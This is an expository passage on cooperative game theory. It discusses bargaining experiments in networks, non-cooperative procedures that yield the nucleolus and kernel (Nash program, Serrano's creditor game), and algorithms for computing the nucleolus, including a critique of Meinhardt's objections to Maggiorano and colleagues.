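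The line separates the theories better. Corominas-Bosch's model gives no advantage to the people with two links, because the extra link between them is irrelevant in its equilibrium. Yet participants with two links earned more than those with one. Charness and colleagues suggest that having only one connection may make people feel nervous or weak. Another explanation, from balanced bargaining, is that these people have no alternative. But balanced bargaining predicts a gap of 700 between the middle and the ends, much larger than the average gaps of about 210 in one set of sessions and 160 in the other.

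The single buyer with two sellers also earned much less than the core allows, but outcomes moved towards the prediction with experience. After the fourth repetition, the experimenters added a link between the two networks. In some sessions it connected the single buyer to a seller in the other network, which changes nobody's payoff in the core. That buyer's average payoff rose to between 1,924 and 1,974, and payoffs in the other network barely changed.

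In the remaining sessions, the new link connected one of the two competing sellers to a buyer in the other network. Any of the four sellers could then be the one left without a buyer, so every seller gets only 200 in the core. The average earnings of the two sellers in the four-person network fell from between 1,119 and 1,262 to between 729 and 934, although neither was part of the new link. The difference between the two kinds of link was highly significant (p = 0.002). The core predicts the direction of these changes well, but it predicts their size badly. Corominas-Bosch's model, which makes the same predictions here, did no better on exact amounts, and the data rejected nine of its eleven point predictions.

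Charness and colleagues also found that people's willingness to accept an offer depended strongly on what others in the same position had received earlier. In a market with many balanced outcomes, such precedents could plausibly determine which one people settle on, and that outcome need not be the nucleolus.

### Procedures that lead to the solutions

Stability and balance describe an agreement, but not how people reach it. Nash argued in 1953 that a solution is more convincing if it also results from self-interested play in a bargaining game with explicit rules. Economists call the search for such games the *Nash program*. Nash wrote of the axioms and the negotiation model that "each helps to justify and clarify the other".

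In Nash's own game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a sum. They get what they demand if the sum covers both demands, and otherwise they get nothing. Any two demands that add up to the full sum are an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only their demand. Nash therefore assumed that the players are slightly unsure how large the sum is, so that a larger demand raises the risk that both get nothing. As the uncertainty disappears, the demands approach the Nash solution, which is an equal split when the players care only about money.

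In Rubinstein's 1982 game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1 until one accepts the other's offer, and each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by a factor δ < 1. The game has only one *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a pair of plans that are best responses to each other at every point in the game, so neither player relies on a threat they would not carry out. In this equilibrium, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other player accepts the rest at once. At δ = 0.9 the shares are about 0.53 and 0.47, and they approach one half each as δ approaches 1.

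#### Serrano's game for creditors

In 1995, Serrano extended this approach to an estate with any number of creditors. A creditor with the largest claim proposes a division in which nobody gets more than their claim. The others respond one after another. A creditor who accepts takes the offer and leaves. If a creditor rejects the offer, that creditor and the proposer pool it with the proposer's current share and divide the total by the contested garment rule, and the creditor leaves with their part. The proposer keeps what remains after the last response. The only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome is the nucleolus of the estate game.

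The three wives have claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate of 200, and wife 3 proposes a division. If she offers the nucleolus, (50, 75, 75), the others gain nothing by rejecting it. Wife 1 would divide 50 + 75 = 125 with wife 3 and get 50 again, and wife 2 would divide 75 + 75 = 150 with wife 3 and get 75 again.

A greedy offer doesn't help wife 3. If she proposes to keep all 200, wife 1 rejects and gets 50, then wife 2 rejects and gets half of the remaining 150, so wife 3 still ends up with 75. Offering wife 1 too much leaves wife 3 worse off. If she proposes (100, 0, 100), wife 1 accepts, wife 2 rejects and gets 50, and wife 3 is left with 50.

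The general proof relies on the fact that, under the contested garment rule, neither creditor's award falls when the amount to divide rises, and the award of the creditor with the larger claim always rises. So if the proposer gets more under the rule, the other creditor gets at least as much as before.

The proposer can secure their nucleolus share by offering the nucleolus, because it agrees with the rule for every pair. They can't get more. Each responder takes the larger of the offer and the award from the rule, so the proposer never leaves a negotiation with more than the rule allows, and their share never grows from one negotiation to the next. If the proposer gets at least their nucleolus share, every other creditor therefore gets at least theirs too. The nucleolus shares add up to the whole estate, so everyone gets exactly their nucleolus share.

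The proof also shows why the largest claimant has to propose. If wife 1 proposes instead, the most she can get is 50, and she can get it by offering either the nucleolus or (50, 100, 50). Wife 2 would get 100 by rejecting the second offer, and wife 3 would get 50, so both might as well accept it. In this equilibrium outcome, wife 3 gets half as much as wife 2 despite having a larger claim. This can happen because wife 1's award under the rule stays at 50 as the total she divides with wife 2 rises from 100 to 200.

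Iñarra and colleagues describe a simple game that can lead to the contested garment rule. One of two creditors proposes a division. If the other rejects it, they toss a fair coin, and the winner collects their full claim, or the whole estate if the claim is larger. The loser gets what is left. With 125 to divide, wife 1 would get 100 if she won and nothing if she lost, for an average of 50. Wife 3 would get 125 or 25, for an average of 75. Each would accept an offer equal to her average if she cares only about the average, and these averages are the amounts under the contested garment rule. Someone who dislikes risk would accept less, so the proposer could offer her less.

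It has been hard to extend such procedures to all games. Iñarra and colleagues report that Serrano's earlier game (1993) leads to the nucleolus in every superadditive game with three players, but that the result extends to more players only if the class of games is restricted. Serrano attributes part of the difficulty to the nucleolus's lack of monotonicity. The proof for creditors works because no creditor loses when the amount to divide grows. In the four-player game where player 1 loses 2 when the total rises by 12, a proposer might do better by making the total smaller. Later papers by Arin and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues gave procedures for another restricted class of games, in which users share the cost of a facility such as a runway.

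#### Bargaining between pairs

Serrano (1997) reinterpreted the kernel by treating each pair's dispute as a two-person bargaining problem, with outside options taken from the pair's reduced game. A division is in the pre-kernel when Nash's solution to each of these problems leaves it unchanged. Serrano also gave a bargaining game whose stationary equilibria, in which players' actions don't depend on the history of play, lead to the kernel.

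Chang and Hu gave a related procedure in *A non-cooperative interpretation of the kernel* (2017). Two randomly chosen players bargain over their joint surplus, and their outside options again come from the reduced game. Because any pair may be chosen, an agreement can last only if no pair would change it. This fits the interpretation of the pre-kernel as a test of an existing agreement. It also means that such a procedure does not favour the equal split in the two-by-two market over any other balanced division.

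In 1998, Serrano and Shimomura extended the reinterpretation to players whose utility is not transferable. Their extension agrees with Nash's solution in ordinary two-person problems, but it can give several answers when the set of possible utilities is not convex. In one example, two people share two dollars, and each values a second dollar four times as much as the first. The extension gives three answers: an equal split, and the two divisions that give one person 1⅜ dollars and the other ⅝.

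### How much the rules for disagreement decide

It is easy to design a game that leads to a given solution. Serrano describes a trivial one, which Bergin and Duggan analysed in 1999. If all the players name the same division and it belongs to the solution, they get it. Otherwise, something bad happens to everyone. This works for the nucleolus, the Shapley value or any other solution, so it is not evidence for any of them. A procedure is informative only if its rules are reasonable for some reason besides producing the desired result.

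By this standard, Serrano's game for creditors supports only part of the argument for the nucleolus. If we replace the contested garment rule with proportional division between the proposer and each creditor who rejects, the same proof shows that the equilibrium is proportional division among all the creditors. The game therefore shows how a two-person rule can determine a division among many selfish negotiators, but it gives no reason to choose one two-person rule over another. The coin toss doesn't provide an independent reason either, because its equal odds and its limits on what the winner can take already contain the contested garment rule.

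The dependence on the rules is especially clear in Montero's (2006) procedure for voting games. In each round, a randomly selected player proposes a winning coalition and a division of 1 among its members. If any member rejects the proposal, the players try again. If each player's selection probability equals their share in the nucleolus, the expected equilibrium payoffs also equal the nucleolus.

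For example, suppose one party has two votes, three others have one each, and a majority needs three votes. The nucleolus is (⅖, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕). Ignoring the cost of delay, the large party can win the support of a small one for ⅕ and keep ⅘. A small party can form a majority either with the large party or with the other two small ones, and in both cases it pays ⅖ and keeps ⅗. If the small parties choose the large one a third of the time, its expected payoff is

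⅖ × ⅘ + ⅗ × ⅓ × ⅖ = ⅖.

Montero's result shows that the nucleolus is self-consistent as a measure of voting power, but can't explain why parties would have those chances of proposing.

The market with one seller and two buyers shows how much the outcome can depend on what follows a rejection. The next table gives the outcomes of three procedures. In the first two, the seller and buyer A alternate offers, and the payoffs shown are the limits as the risk of a breakdown or the cost of delay approaches zero.

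| What happens after a rejection | Seller | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a small risk that the talks end for good, and the seller then sells to B for 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The seller may leave at any time and sell to B for 0.6, and delay is slightly costly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A randomly chosen proposer has made an offer to everyone else, and must now leave the market | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

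In the first procedure, the seller and buyer A both have to consider what they would get if the talks collapsed, so they split the gain over those amounts and reach the pre-kernel. In the second, the seller could get about half without an outside option. The seller's threat to leave for 0.6 is credible only if buyer A offers less, so buyer A offers 0.6 and the seller accepts.

The third procedure, a version of one by Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), gives the Shapley value on average. If the seller proposes, a rejection would leave the buyers with nothing to share, so the seller keeps 1. If buyer A proposes, a rejection would leave the seller and buyer B with 0.6 to split, so A offers each of them 0.3 and keeps 0.4. If buyer B proposes, a rejection would leave the other two with 1 to split, so B offers each of them ½ and keeps nothing. Serrano points out that a rejected offer has no further effect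 in this procedure, whereas in the game for creditors it determines how much the two people divide.

The pre-kernel therefore suits negotiations that may break down against the wishes of both sides. If buyer B's offer stays open while the seller talks to buyer A, the strategic argument supports a price of 0.6, and splitting the remaining 0.4 needs a different justification.

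## Computing the two solutions

The pre-nucleolus of a three-player game is easy to find by hand, but a 30-player game has more than a billion coalitions. A method for dividing the costs of a large network or the profits of a large market must work for games with that many coalitions.

### A sequence of linear programs

We can compute the pre-nucleolus by following its definition. First we choose a pre-imputation x and a number t so as to

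minimise t, subject to v(S) − x(S) ≤ t for every coalition S other than N and the empty set.

This is a linear program, and the divisions that solve it form the least core. If the least core contains more than one division, some coalitions get the same total in all of them. The excesses of these coalitions can no longer change, so we set them aside and minimise the largest excess of the others without leaving the least core. We repeat this until only one division is left. *Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) credits the procedure to Maschler. Each step removes at least one dimension from the set of remaining divisions, so n steps are always enough, as *Flow Games with Public Arcs* notes.

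*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) uses a convex game in which four players together earn 10. The coalitions {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} earn 6 each, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} earn 3 each, and every other coalition earns nothing. The excesses of {4} and {1, 2, 3} always add up to −4, so the largest excess is at least −2, and it can equal −2 only if player 4 gets 2. Player 3 must also get 2, by the same argument with {3} and {1, 2, 4}. Players 1 and 2 share the remaining 6, and player 1 can get anything from 2 to 3 without raising any excess above −2.

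The least core is therefore the segment from (2, 4, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 2, 2). Among the coalitions whose total payoffs vary along this segment, {1} has an excess of −x₁, {2, 3} has an excess of x₁ − 5, and the others have smaller excesses. The larger of −x₁ and x₁ − 5 is smallest at x₁ = 2½, so the second program gives (2½, 3½, 2, 2).

A coalition should be set aside only if it has the largest excess at every point of the least core. A computer normally returns a single solution of the first program, which is not enough to identify these coalitions. If it returns (3, 3, 2, 2), for example, {2, 3} also has the largest excess, −2, but fixing the total of {2, 3} would leave us stuck at (3, 3, 2, 2). We can use the dual program instead, which assigns weights to the coalitions. Any coalition with a positive weight in an optimal dual solution has the largest excess throughout the least core. Here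 {4} and {1, 2, 3} can have weights of ½ each. At least one coalition always has a positive weight, so every step fixes the total of at least one new coalition.

### What makes large games hard

Each program starts with 2ⁿ − 2 constraints. If the input is a complete list of worths, it is about as long as the program, and a computer can solve the program in time that grows moderately with the input's length. *Computing the Nucleolus by Solving a Prolonged Simplex Algorithm* describes a fast method of this general kind for any game that has an imputation.

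But large games usually have a short description, such as a map of a network or the number of votes each party has. We then want a *polynomial-time* algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of that description. In every game, some set of at most 2n − 2 coalitions is enough to determine the nucleolus, but finding those coalitions is as hard as computing the nucleolus.

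For several classes of games, computing the nucleolus is *NP-hard*. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Faigle, Kern and Kuipers proved NP-hardness in 1998 for games in which users share the cost of the cheapest network connecting them to a source, by showing that a fast algorithm for the nucleolus would also solve the minimum cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Maggiorano and colleagues list similar results for weighted voting games, flow games, and markets in which people can sign several contracts.

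These results concern the worst cases in a class, which may be unusual. For example, *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (2008) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of players and the largest weight. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result, because a weight with 100 digits takes little space to write down but would make the algorithm impractically slow. Parties in a parliament have at most a few hundred votes each, so the hardness result doesn't prevent us from computing the nucleolus of their voting game.

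### Structured games with fast algorithms

Ignoring coalitions that can't affect the answer can make a large game manageable. When the core is not empty, we can drop any coalition that would earn as much by splitting into separate groups. In a market where each person buys or sells one unit, this leaves only single traders and seller-buyer pairs. With ten sellers and ten buyers, 120 of more than a million coalitions remain. Bateni and colleagues shortened the linear programs in a similar way for markets where only one side can sign several contracts.

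We can also leave the constraints unlisted and look for a violated one when we need it. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* gives general conditions under which this works. The main one is that, for any division in the least core, we can quickly find the coalition with the largest excess among those whose totals still vary. We must also be able to test quickly whether a division is in the least core, and the worths must not be too long to write down.

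In 1978, Megiddo published the first polynomial-time algorithm for the nucleolus, for games in which users share the cost of a tree-shaped network. Later algorithms cover bankruptcy, airport, matching and shortest-path games, among others. Three papers from 2026 add further classes, each of which includes a game that is easy to recognise.

In flow games, each player owns a one-way link that can carry one unit, and a coalition earns the largest flow it can send from a source to a destination. If players 1 and 2 own parallel links that both lead to player 3's link, we get the glove game. If the third link is instead public, so that anyone can use it, players 1 and 2 can each earn 1 alone but only 1 together. The core is then empty, and the pre-nucleolus gives them ½ each. An algorithm by Potters and colleagues (2006) for games with public links required a non-empty core, but the new algorithm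 also works when the core is empty. It finds the worst-treated coalition by computing a minimum-cost flow, a standard network problem. If the links have different capacities, computing the nucleolus is NP-hard.

Liu and colleagues study matroids, which generalise networks. In a network, the players own links, and a coalition earns 1 for each *spanning tree* it can form, provided the trees share no links. A spanning tree is a minimal set of links that connects all the places. On a triangle, any two links form a spanning tree, so the game is the three-player majority game.

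The algorithm starts from a largest possible collection of separate trees. If the core is not empty and link b could replace link a in one of these trees, the owner of b must get at least as much as the owner of a. Otherwise, the new tree's owners would get less than the 1 they can earn. A polynomial number of such comparisons replaces the exponentially many coalition constraints and sorts the players into levels, which determine the nucleolus. When the core is empty, as on the triangle, the algorithm starts instead from a collection of trees with fractional weights.

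*The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* (Liu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the nucleolus of certain games on networks when the core is not empty. The networks have two kinds of places, such as suppliers and customers. A coalition of links earns 1 for each disjoint set of its links that connects every supplier to a customer and every customer to a supplier, directly or through other places. With two suppliers, two customers and all four links between them, each pair of links that share no endpoint earns 1. This is the game with two separate partnerships, in which every player gets ½.

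### Finding the pre-kernel by transfers

The pre-kernel is defined by conditions on pairs of players, so we can look for a point in it by correcting one pair at a time. Maschler proposed such a method in 1965, and Stearns proved in 1968 that it converges to a point in the kernel. In the version for the pre-kernel, we find the two players whose surpluses over each other differ the most and transfer half the difference to the player with the larger surplus. We then recompute the surpluses and repeat. The version for the kernel also limits each transfer so that the player giving up utility keeps at least what they could earn alone.

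At the equal split of 42, player 3's surplus over player 1 is 12 and player 1's surplus over player 3 is −8. The difference of 20 is the largest for any pair, so player 1 gives half of it, 10, to player 3, and this single transfer reaches (4, 14, 24). From (9, 19, 14), however, the largest difference is 15, and each transfer halves it, to 7½, 3¾ and so on. After ten transfers the difference is below 0.02, but it never reaches 0. The scheme therefore gives an approximation that we can make as close as we like.

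Bateni and colleagues observe that a model of how people bargain in networks leads to essentially the same adjustments, so the scheme is interesting as a description of bargaining as well as a computing method. But its result can depend on where it starts. In the two-by-two market, if the sellers start with 0.2 each and the buyers with 0.8 each, every pair is already balanced, so no transfer takes place and the scheme never reaches the pre-nucleolus.

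### Meinhardt's least-squares method

Meinhardt's method adjusts all the payoffs at once. It starts with a payoff vector and finds each player's best coalition against every other player. If these coalitions stayed the best, the balance conditions would be linear equations, one for each pair of players. Adding the condition that the payoffs sum to v(N) gives n(n − 1)/2 + 1 equations for n payoffs, so usually no payoffs satisfy them all. The method takes the payoffs that minimise the sum of the squared errors, finds the best coalitions again, and repeats until the coalitions stop changing.

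Meinhardt works through the four-player game of Maggiorano and colleagues, starting with player 1 getting everything.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 2.65 | 2.46 | 1.62 | 10.19 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 3.33 | 2.01 | 2.20 | 10.13 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The payoffs from the first two rounds don't add up to 10 because the requirement that they do is only one of seven equations, and the errors spread over all of them. The payoffs from the third round satisfy every equation exactly.

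According to a theorem in Meinhardt's 2013 book, the method reaches a pre-kernel point of any game in at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 rounds, which is 5 for four players. Unlike the transfer scheme, it therefore finishes after finitely many steps. Meinhardt reports that n + 1 rounds are typically enough. The point it finds is certain to be the pre-nucleolus only if the pre-kernel has no other points.

Meinhardt gives the running time as O(n³), but this covers only solving the equations in one round. Given the proven limit on the number of rounds, solving the equations could take O(n⁵) time in total. More importantly, neither figure includes the search for the best coalitions. With 35 players, there are 1,190 ordered pairs, each with about 8.6 billion coalitions to choose from.

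The claim of polynomial time therefore depends on the assumption that some other algorithm can find the maximum surpluses quickly. Meinhardt doesn't consider this assumption critical, because the method's software has handled games with up to 35 players on a computer with 3 terabytes of memory. That is more than enough for many applications, but each additional player doubles the number of worths, so success with 35 players is not evidence that the running time is polynomial.

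Meinhardt also hopes that a simpler characterisation of the nucleolus will lead to a fast algorithm for every game. This seems unlikely, because the NP-hardness results are about finding the payoffs and hold however we characterise them.

### Convex games and the ellipsoid method

In a convex game, we can find the largest complaint without checking every coalition. The negative of the excess is a *submodular* function f, which means that f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for every two coalitions S and T. We can minimise such functions in polynomial time. We can find the maximum surpluses in the same way by considering only coalitions that contain i but not j, so Meinhardt's assumption is true for convex games.

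In 2001, Faigle, Kern and Kuipers combined fast searches of this kind with the *ellipsoid method* in *On the computation of the nucleolus of cooperative games*. The method looks for a point in a region, such as the set of divisions at which no excess is above t. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain the region. If some coalition has an excess above t at the centre, its constraint rules out half of the ellipsoid, and we enclose the other half in a smaller ellipsoid. Each step needs only one violated constraint, so we never have to list them all.

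Faigle and colleagues combined the ellipsoid method with the transfer scheme to find a division in both the least core and the pre-kernel. If the pre-kernel contains exactly one core point, as it does in a convex game, that division is the nucleolus. Their result applies to every class of games in which we can quickly find the largest complaint at any division.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. The number of steps depends on how many digits the worths have, and rounding errors can build up until the result is wrong. A *combinatorial* algorithm, which works with the coalitions directly, would therefore be valuable.

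### The reduced-game algorithm

Maggiorano and colleagues avoid the ellipsoid method by dividing a convex game into smaller ones. They first compute the largest excess in the least core and find a coalition S that has this excess at every least-core point. Since the nucleolus is in the least core, this excess determines the total payoff to S in the nucleolus, and therefore the total for everyone else. In a convex game, these totals determine the reduced games of the two groups even though the individual payoffs are still unknown, for the reason given in the proof that the pre-kernel is a single point. Both reduced games are also convex, and the algorithm repeats the procedure in each until every group has one player.

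For example, when the estate is 200, {1} and {2, 3} both have the largest excess, −50, at every least-core point, so wife 1 gets 50 and the other two get 150 in total.

At this stage wife 2 could still get anything from 50 to 100. In the reduced game of wives 2 and 3, each could work alone for 0, or pay wife 1 50 to form a coalition worth 0, so each is worth 0. Together they have 150. Paying each of them 75 minimizes the largest excess, which is then −75. The algorithm therefore returns (50, 75, 75), as in the Mishna.

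To find the least core, the algorithm begins with a guess for t that is too low and tests whether any division keeps all excesses at or below it. The test leaves out one player. Each coalition of the others has a lower limit on its total payoff, from its own constraint, and an upper limit, from the constraint on everyone outside it. Once these limits are adjusted, a theorem by Frank shows that suitable payoffs exist exactly when no coalition's lower limit is above its upper limit.

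If the test fails, it produces a family of coalitions in which every player appears equally often. Since t can't be lower than the family's average excess, that average becomes the next guess for t. In the estate game, {1} and {2, 3} form such a family, with an average of −50. The search takes at most 2n − 2 rounds.

Kuipers had proposed a similar algorithm in an unpublished manuscript in 1996, but Maggiorano and colleagues found an error in it. Kuipers assumed that, after several divisions of the players, a coalition would do best by hiring either all the departed players or none. The four-player game is a counterexample. When players 3 and 4 have left with 2 each, player 2 can hire player 3 alone, earn 3 and keep 1. Hiring both would cost 4 and still earn 3. Kuipers's formula would give player 2 alone a value of 0, so players 1 and 2 would get 3 each instead of 2½ and 3½.

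The corrected algorithm considers every combination of departed groups. After k divisions there are 2ᵏ combinations, but choosing the best one is another submodular minimisation problem, so the algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

### Meinhardt's objection

Meinhardt argued in 2025, and again in a January 2026 revision, that the algorithm of Maggiorano and colleagues can't compute the nucleolus. The core and the pre-kernel also have the reduced game property, so this property can't distinguish the nucleolus from other points in the least core. According to Meinhardt, the algorithm could pick any of these points and at best check a nucleolus that someone had already found.

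Meinhardt supports this with the same four-player game. At the least-core point (2, 4, 2, 2), player 1 leaves with 2. The nucleolus of the reduced game for players 2, 3 and 4 is (4, 2, 2), but they get (3½, 2, 2) in the nucleolus of the original game.

The calculation is correct, but the algorithm never makes this reduction. Player 1 can get anything from 2 to 3 in the least core, so the algorithm has no basis for fixing player 1's payoff at 2. It can start only with {3}, {4}, {1,2,4} or {1,2,3}, because only these coalitions have the largest excess throughout the least core. If it starts with {3}, player 3 gets 2 and the other three players divide 8. The least core of their reduced game gives player 4 a payoff of 2, which leaves 6 for players 1 and 2. Player 2 is worth 1 alone and player 1 is worth 0, so player 2 gets 3½ and player 1 gets 2½. The algorithm therefore finds the nucleolus without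 using it as an input.

The algorithm relies on both the reduced game property and the uniqueness of the nucleolus. Meinhardt is right that the property alone doesn't identify the nucleolus, but the reduced game has only one nucleolus, so finding it gives the remaining players' payoffs in the original nucleolus. The same argument would fail for the core, because a reduced game usually has many core points.

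Meinhardt also objects that a step of the algorithm refers to the nucleolus before anyone has computed it. The proof names the unknown payoffs, but the calculation uses only their total for the departing group, which is already known from the least core, so the objection doesn't show that the algorithm is wrong. Maggiorano and colleagues do not seem to have replied to it, and the current version of their paper doesn't mention Meinhardt.

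Meinhardt has a stronger case on speed. If minimising a submodular function takes p evaluations, Maggiorano and colleagues' upper limit on how many times their algorithm looks up a worth is proportional to n³p³. For the combinatorial method they cite, p is about n⁵, so the limit is about n¹⁸. Ignoring constant factors, this is lower than 2ⁿ only for games with more than about 125 players. Their preliminary estimate for the ellipsoid method is higher still, but they caution that neither estimate is likely to be tight.

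Meinhardt compares a more favourable estimate for their algorithm, n⁸, with n³ for the least-squares method. This comparison is unfair, because only the first estimate includes the search for coalitions. If we include the search in both, the least-squares method needs fewer than n² searches per round and fewer than n²/2 rounds in a convex game, so it looks up at most about n⁴p/2 worths, or n⁹/2 with the same value of p. If the 2013 theorem on the number of rounds is correct, Meinhardt's method still has a much better guarantee for convex games than the algorithm it was meant to replace.
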